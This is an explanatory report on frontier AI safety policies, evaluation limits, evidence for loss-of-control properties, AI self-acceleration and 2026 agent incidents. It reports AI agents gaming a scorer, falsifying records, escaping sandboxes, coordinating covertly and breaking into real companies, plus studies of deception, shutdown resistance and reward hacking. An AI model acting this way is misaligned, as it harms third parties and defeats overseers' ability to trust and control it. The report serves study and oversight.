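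The rule's weakness is that nobody knows at what level of effective compute a dangerous ability will appear. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute by measures such as a model's error in predicting text, but Du and colleagues found that this error can be a poor guide to which abilities will appear next. A sixfold margin is generous if a dangerous ability grows slowly with effective compute, but it could be too small if the ability appears abruptly.

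Anthropic also had a plan in case its tests failed. If a model turned out to have passed the next level during training, the company would lock down its weights and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous. Few companies had written down what they would do if they found they had misjudged their own product, but the plan took effect only after someone discovered the mistake.

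### What the policies require now

Anthropic abandoned most of these numbers in October 2024. In the change log of its current policy, Anthropic explains that testing every three months left teams too little time to be thorough, so it extended the interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. It also stopped relying on a fixed list of tests, which might miss new risks, and required its staff to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

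In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. As amended up to July, it contains no test interval based on computing power. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, covering the tests it ran, the precautions it took and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than any model it has already analysed in public. An accidentally created general intelligence would not trigger this deadline unless the company recognised what the model could do.

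Anthropic's promise to pause is also now conditional. It commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it may choose to pause in others. It argues that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thinks it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place promises that Anthropic would not follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and points out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

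OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Under its two thresholds, a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases either kind of model, and also during development for a Critical one. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds and gave no details of its tests. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

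A threshold can also be hard to apply after a model has reached it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to count as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused the company of leaving out safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Yet in 2025 OpenAI had listed this ability, which it called long-range autonomy, among those for which it was still developing tests.

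Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 because its models were reaching thresholds that it had mostly drawn up in 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that the company had made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, even though monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing power.

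Both companies' policies set thresholds for particular dangers rather than for general intelligence. This is sensible, because a test for hacking is easier to write than one for generality, but an ability that neither policy lists may receive less attention. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now deals with it through rules on how people may use its products. If the coding company from the earlier sections copied either policy, it would test its assistant for biology, but no threshold would prompt it to test how well the assistant persuades customers not to cancel.

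### How far a first score can fall short

Even a test for the right ability can underestimate a model. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that no one could yet put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. If a model fails a test, its developers learn only that it failed with the prompts, tools and training they gave it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's first score and its best one.

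For example, in the ARC-AGI-3 results described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost five times as high, and Astra also gained a great deal, after a change to the software around them, without retraining. These gains may be unusually large, because remembering recent events is very useful in a game and the standard set-up made it difficult. The results don't establish how large the gain would be in chemistry, but they show that a test can miss most of what a model can do for reasons unrelated to its weights.

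Safety training can also hide an ability. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may score zero on a weapons test even though it could answer every question. In 2023 Anthropic expected that anyone who stole a model could almost certainly remove such training for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the original training. It therefore counted a model as dangerous if extra work costing no more than that 1 per cent would make it dangerous.

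Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time looks harmless if testers let it try only once. If the attempts are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Retrying is of little use when each failure does serious harm, as in surgery, but it greatly helps an agent whose attempts each cost a few pence.

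A modest gap could use up the safety margin in Anthropic's original rule. In the worked example, the company discovered at 396 units of effective compute that the model had triggered its tests, and the dangerous level was 600. If better tools then made the model as capable as one trained with twice the effective compute, it would match a model at 792 units, past the dangerous level.

A better set-up makes a better product, so companies have good commercial reasons to close the elicitation gap for skills they can sell, but much less reason to close it for abilities no customer has asked for. An unplanned ability is therefore more likely than a planned one to have a large gap, and a customer may be the first to close it.

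### When the tests cannot settle the level

In early August 2026, while still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, but the company was already strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical before releasing the model in September.

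"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached". Testers can rule out an ability only if the model fails a task that a model with the ability would pass. To confirm the ability, they need to see the model do the dangerous thing, or something very like it. They can do neither when the model passes every easy test and nobody has yet run a hard enough one.

Anthropic had the same problem in biology. Its explanation of the 2026 rewrite said that preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is different from working in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether it was, but the results were still ambiguous,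 partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Both companies took precautions while unsure whether their models had crossed a threshold, so a threshold can be useful even without a clear answer. It is less useful for persuading others, since Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give other companies and governments a clear reason to act, and it concedes that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

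METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has run out of hard enough tasks as well. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. It said the figures it published in June were not robust. Estimates become unstable when few tasks are long enough to challenge the model. If a set contained only five such tasks, one lucky success would raise the model's score on them by 20 percentage points. METR can still tell that these models are more capable than earlier ones, but it can no longer tell by how much.

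### Whether models recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic had already written in 2023 that a misaligned model at level 4 might be aware enough to conceal its abilities. Its current policy does not guarantee that it will always be able to show its models are safe from sabotage, because the models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

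Evaluation awareness is difficult to measure, because a model can recognise a test without understanding that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that language models often identified evaluations correctly, but the models might have recognised published questions from their training. When Uuk and colleagues reviewed the study, all three raters judged that it did not adequately measure what it claimed to.

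A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will look safer than it is, while one that recognises an obviously invented story may act out the plot and look more dangerous than it is. A developer who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell which way the results are distorted.

### Grading the evidence on loss of control

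In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of the experimental evidence that AI systems have the properties they would need to escape control. They took eight such properties from earlier writings on how a power-seeking system might escape control. They then compared 19 influential studies with the claims people base on them. Several studies covered more than one property, so the review contains 25 assessments.

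Each assessment covers three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether an experiment measures the property itself or something that resembles it. Content validity is how much of the property the experiment covers. For instance, a study that tests whether a model can rent a server covers only a small part of what a model would need to survive on its own. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

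Three of the researchers independently graded each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and the majority decided. If any grade was insufficient, the assessment counted as "speculative". Otherwise, if at least two grades were reasonable, it counted as "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. The rest were "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The researchers then combined the assessments for each property and checked how much stricter or more lenient grading would change the verdict.

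| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict | With stricter grading | With more lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning the wrong goal from a sound reward | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
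| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: earning reward in unintended ways | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
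| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible". Most of the experiments showed what the theorists had warned of, but usually in artificial settings.

The evidence on deception is the broadest, and it supports the only "weakly plausible" verdict that holds under stricter grading. Several independent groups produced deceptive behaviour in different experiments, but in most of these experiments the researchers had told the model to pursue a goal or strongly steered it towards deception. Uuk and colleagues say this leaves open whether a model would develop deceptive aims during ordinary training. They also cite Summerfield and colleagues, who compare such research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s and warn that researchers may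 be mistaking behaviour with a simpler explanation for human-like strategy.

Lynch and colleagues tested self-preservation by putting 16 leading models in staged crises where they faced being shut down. Some took harmful action to prevent it. But the scenarios made harm the only way for a model to protect its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given without caring about their own survival. Some justified their choice as good for the organisation. Russell's coffee robot would also resist shutdown without any survival instinct, so the lack of one would be little reassurance if models resisted shutdown outside the laboratory. A more important limitation of the test is that real situations usually offer other choices.

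Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 per cent of attempts, but neither further training against cheating nor training the models to be harmless eliminated it. The result suggests that a developer who finds reward hacking can't count on removing it. It doesn't show how often the problem would arise without training designed to encourage it.

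The two studies of replication have conflicting results. Pan and colleagues reported that models could copy themselves, while Black and colleagues tested many of the separate skills involved and found that models fell short. Neither study showed a model surviving for long against realistic obstacles, such as paying for computers and avoiding detection. That ability bears most directly on whether people could still stop a system that had turned against them, and the evidence on it is among the most limited.

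Situational awareness received the only negative verdict and the only "highly" grade in the review. Phuong and colleagues tested whether models could work out and use facts about their own circumstances, and the models largely failed. Positive results in other studies could reflect memory rather than self-knowledge, as could the earlier finding that GPT-4 could answer questions about its own design. The negative verdict is reassuring about the models in those studies, because a system that doesn't know when it is being tested can't deliberately behave better in tests. But it is the only verdict that reverses under more lenient grading, and it may already be out of date, since Bengio and colleagues report that newer models recognise tests more often.

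#### What "weakly plausible" means

The verdicts grade the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. A behavior may be common even if the evidence for it is weak. An excellent study might also prove that a model cheats once in every thousand attempts, which would make cheating "highly plausible" but rare. "Weakly plausible" therefore can't be converted into a probability that a system acts against its developers' intentions. Uuk and colleagues also declined to combine the eight properties into an overall estimate for loss of control, because nobody knows how they would interact.

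The grades are fairly rough. The raters chose the middle grade nearly four times out of five, so the scale often fails to separate a good study from a mediocre one. All three agreed on 60 per cent of the grades. A standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance was 0.24, where 1 is perfect. That measure tends to be low when most ratings fall into one category, and one designed for that situation gave 0.67. Five of the positive assessments were one grade short of "highly plausible", so slightly more generous grading could have produced a noticeably more alarming result.

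All three raters list the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, as an affiliation, so a sceptic might suspect them of wanting to find danger. Choosing influential studies also favoured striking results, because experiments in which nothing happens attract little attention. Both factors would probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, yet the raters' verdict was no higher than "weakly plausible".

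The age of the systems skews the findings in the other direction. The researchers searched for studies only until August 2025, and the models in them date from mid-2025 or earlier. By the time the review appeared, Astra had been released and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence about one generation of models does not limit what the next might do, and they describe their verdicts as a baseline for monitoring.

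Newer models and better experiments could improve the evidence, but Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can ever test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions. For example, to prove that a model can keep running on the open internet while people try to shut it down, someone would have to release it there and attempt the shutdown.

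## Measurements of how far AI speeds up its own development

AI now does a growing share of the work of making better AI, such as writing code and running experiments. A company could therefore also reach AGI years earlier than it expected, even if it correctly estimated how much research AGI still required, because AI did that research faster than planned. Its staff would then have less time to test each model and might not fully understand how it was made.

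Companies are deliberately building AI that speeds up its own development. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) mentions a start-up called Recursive, whose website advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence", and the largest developers have the same ambition. Because they intend the self-improvement, the accidental part would be its speed.

### Good's argument and its arithmetic

In 1965 I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Klainerman recounts Good's claim that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

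Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but the improvements could still come at a steady pace, or more and more slowly. The table gives the total time, in months, if the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 70, 100 or 130 per cent as long as the one before.

| Doublings | Ability compared with the start | 70% as long | Same time | 130% as long |
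|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 times | 26 | 36 | 48 |
| 5 | 32 times | 33 | 60 | 109 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 39 | 120 | 511 |

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many doublings there are. If every doubling takes 12 months, growth is exponential, which is fast but not an explosion. A company that expected ten doublings to take ten years, and scheduled its safety research to match, would have just over three years in the first case.

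*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts estimates from real data into a series of this kind. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and it came out on 28 September, according to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). The paper covers only software improvements, because a company can start using a better program almost at once, whereas new chips need factories.

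In their model, software of quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. If AI does all the research, and better software provides proportionally more of it, E grows in step with A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. Economists express this as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, and ask whether it exceeds 1.

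Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of training efficiency through software improvements takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

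The result is very sensitive to the estimates. If λ exceeded β by 0.1 instead of 0.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about five years. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues also warn that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, which could make r too low.

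### What the series leaves out

Taken literally, the model in which a tenfold speed-up takes 17 months implies infinitely many further doublings in the seven weeks after that. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can run only so fast.

Ability also has no natural unit. A new method might let the same computers run twice as many copies of a model, or it might make each copy better at research. Both count as progress in the series, but nobody knows how many extra copies are equivalent to a given improvement in each one.

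In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined the mathematics and found that growth towards infinity by a fixed date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. He describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity by any fixed date. For example, if the nth doubling took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the doublings would keep getting shorter, but their total time would grow without limit. The first ten would take only 35 months, less than ten doublings take in the 70 per cent series. A proof that AI will not become infinitely capable would therefore be little reassurance to planners.

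Ord also considers how long each pass through the loop takes. A large training run can take three months or more, and in the 70 per cent series, the fifth doubling already takes less than that. Developers could shorten the loop by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow. If they could not shorten it, progress could keep accelerating only through larger jumps between one model and the next, which would be harder for safety staff to handle than many small ones.

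Computing power could be a tighter limit. Researchers need it to test ideas, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. They consider the evidence on this mixed. Data could also run short in fields such as biology, where a model would often have to wait for laboratory results. In fields such as programming and mathematics, a model can generate its own attempts and quickly learn which ones succeed.

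The parts of the work that AI does badly limit how much it can speed up its own development. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI does it ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the pace. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to write code faster than people could review it.

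### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. Most of the evidence therefore comes from inside AI companies, and each company chooses its own statistics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the field has no agreed measure and that the published figures may not be the most important ones.

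Anthropic has published the most detailed index. It sorts research tasks by how much of the work AI does, from no involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the task with only high-level human supervision. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI did at least large chunks of the work, under close human direction, in more than 90 per cent of cases, and that no category of work was fully autonomous.

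The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model may overrate another model's independence. The scale could also exaggerate how sudden the change was. If many tasks were already just short of the line between helping and leading, a modest improvement would have moved them over it together, much as exact-match scoring makes steady progress look like a jump.

The share of code written by AI is even easier to misread. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May and over 90 per cent by November, but the people who write the rest may still decide what all of it is for. In November, OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday. This measures how long the agents ran, not whether they did anything useful.

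In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the claim as AI routinely completing research tasks that would take staff days. People still set the overall direction of the work, and Chan and colleagues note that people have to step in when AI cannot complete a task. Astra, for example, failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

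In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the institute's work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

AI has done better on research problems with a clear measure of success. Chan and colleagues cite agents that solved an AI safety problem better than human experts did. They also cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Much of AI development has clear measures of success, so developers may be able to automate a good deal of it before AI has anything like a scientist's judgement.

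### How much faster the research goes

A company could hand over a large share of its research to AI and gain little speed, for instance if its staff spent the time they saved checking the results. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed how Anthropic converted staff productivity into progress. Anthropic had estimated that AI would need to raise productivity by about ten times as much as it had observed before overall progress doubled. The essay's guess is that staff working about five times faster would be enough, and it cites another model that gives a figure of around eight. It also questions whether the fourfold gain in productivity was real.

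In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reached a more worrying result on 5 November, after spending about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was much of the reason. On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

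The two findings conflict less than they appear to. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 60 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.6 times its earlier level. METR's data also ran to late October, so it could include gains that came after Anthropic's September report. METR was far from certain about the speed-up, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, or anything from a useful improvement in productivity to three years' progress in one.

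Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing. In the same response, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had found that AI still could not make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Pistillo and colleagues report that the company expected it might soon meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues did the study, thought it already had.

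Anthropic redacted much of the report, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions keep outsiders from checking evidence that would help them judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

Public measurements may also miss the acceleration altogether. The best public scores on Epoch's index rose at a fairly steady rate from August 2025 to September 2026. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That is much harder to argue once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If companies keep their most capable models internal, a government that relied on the public record would be planning for models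 that the companies had already surpassed.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI doubles the speed of research, that is not yet an explosion. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep progress accelerating if companies added no more staff or computing power. According to Chan and colleagues' account of the findings, AI has not reached that point, but newer systems are probably getting close. Companies have kept adding chips and people, so nobody has directly observed what would happen if they stopped.

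Many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Klainerman would doubt it even if AI greatly sped up its own development. He accepts that AI can improve some of the tools and methods used to build it. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has proposed better algorithms for training the model it runs on. But he doesn't think that improving components under human direction amounts to a self-sustaining process. He expects major advances in AI to need new ideas from people for the foreseeable future.

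Chan and colleagues think that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every three months. If the trend continued, AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They also estimate how many researchers automation could supply. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, which equals the work of 20 million researchers if a day of human research corresponds to 500,000 tokens. They allow for a tenfold error either way and assume that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Even the low estimate of 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers whom the leading companies employ.

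Much of the disagreement is about whether so many artificial researchers could all do useful work, since ten thousand copies might try the same idea or wait for the same chips. Tadepalli distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of computing power. Anthropic's index tracks only the share. If running a model became half as expensive, a company could run twice as many artificial researchers on the same budget, and the index would not change.

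### What people can still check

Faster research leaves less time for oversight, even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion. Companies also have a reason to cut back on oversight, because the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up (Amdahl's law), and once AI does most of the work, human review is the slowest part. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person.

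Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of them. The low review rate is less worrying because most flags are probably false alarms and other AI systems filter them first, but this filtering means that people usually see only the problems AI has selected. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human attention, reviewing them would take almost two years at the normal rate, although staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

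A person's approval may also mean little. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. A manager who approves an agent's plan for the next training run could be just as easy to steer.

If the agents were misaligned, they could weaken the tests or pass their flaws on to the next model through its training data. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle, in which each model is more capable than the last but no better aligned. They do not show that it has happened. Two of the checks they propose would make such a cycle easier to notice. Companies would plant flawed proposals to see whether staff reject them, and would report any line of research in which AI leads every task. Such research could go unnoticed in an overall figure such as Anthropic's 26 per cent, because people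 might still do most of the work elsewhere in the company.

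## Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their limits

In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems that their developers had never meant them to touch. The incidents affected real companies, and nobody had set out to make the agents misbehave, whereas most of the laboratory evidence that Uuk and colleagues reviewed came from staged scenarios. However, most of the incidents began in tests of hacking skill, so they are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use.

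### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and prove it by retrieving hidden data called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that keep its public models from hacking so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. The incident that followed involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

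According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that handle requests for the company's data, and they copied four private code repositories. They gained administrator access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after getting into the first of these programs.

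Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents that had by then gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own cloud systems. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI staff compared stolen login details with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same attackers.

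OpenAI stopped the test that day and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had missed because it was little used.

### Signs that OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it posted a note requesting the file to a shared service that supplied agents with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had used it to help one another reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

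A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, removed the access the agents had used and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

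The responders handled a security fault competently, but they did not ask why agents that were supposed to work alone had been breaking into the service together. About a day after the tests resumed, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

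OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before its deployment had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access to the model while building new tests.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

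OpenAI reported that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already knew that their tasks could not be solved. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. They expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they did not rely on this method. They broke into a real company partly to learn how to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not included.

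More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack took part in it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

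The agents also tried to falsify their records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained false entries, and as far as the investigators could tell, all of these were small trials. The agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no case where they reasoned about fooling people, though a false record would also mislead a human reader.

In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to read the records, though they say the AI is often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions and let the company remove confidential details, though they say they noted any removal important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside analysis covered only a short period in July. The analysis therefore did not examine how the behaviour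 had developed in training.

OpenAI's own investigation found that some forms of cheating had become more common during the training that produced the model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned the reward, which made it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI also thinks the message board grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which agents had learned that sharing information helps.

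### Four break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In each case, the exercise was to retrieve a flag from a made-up company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

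In one case, the made-up company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real and continued anyway.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It wrote early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's data. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

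The third model, which was unreleased, broke into a company's application and stopped when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually kept attacking. Its decision to stop in the original run, which looked like the best behaviour of the three models, may therefore have been lucky for the company.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified the three cases the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

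Anthropic first described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and treated real systems as part of the exercise. It later withdrew much of this explanation. Anthropic now says that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what it believed, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

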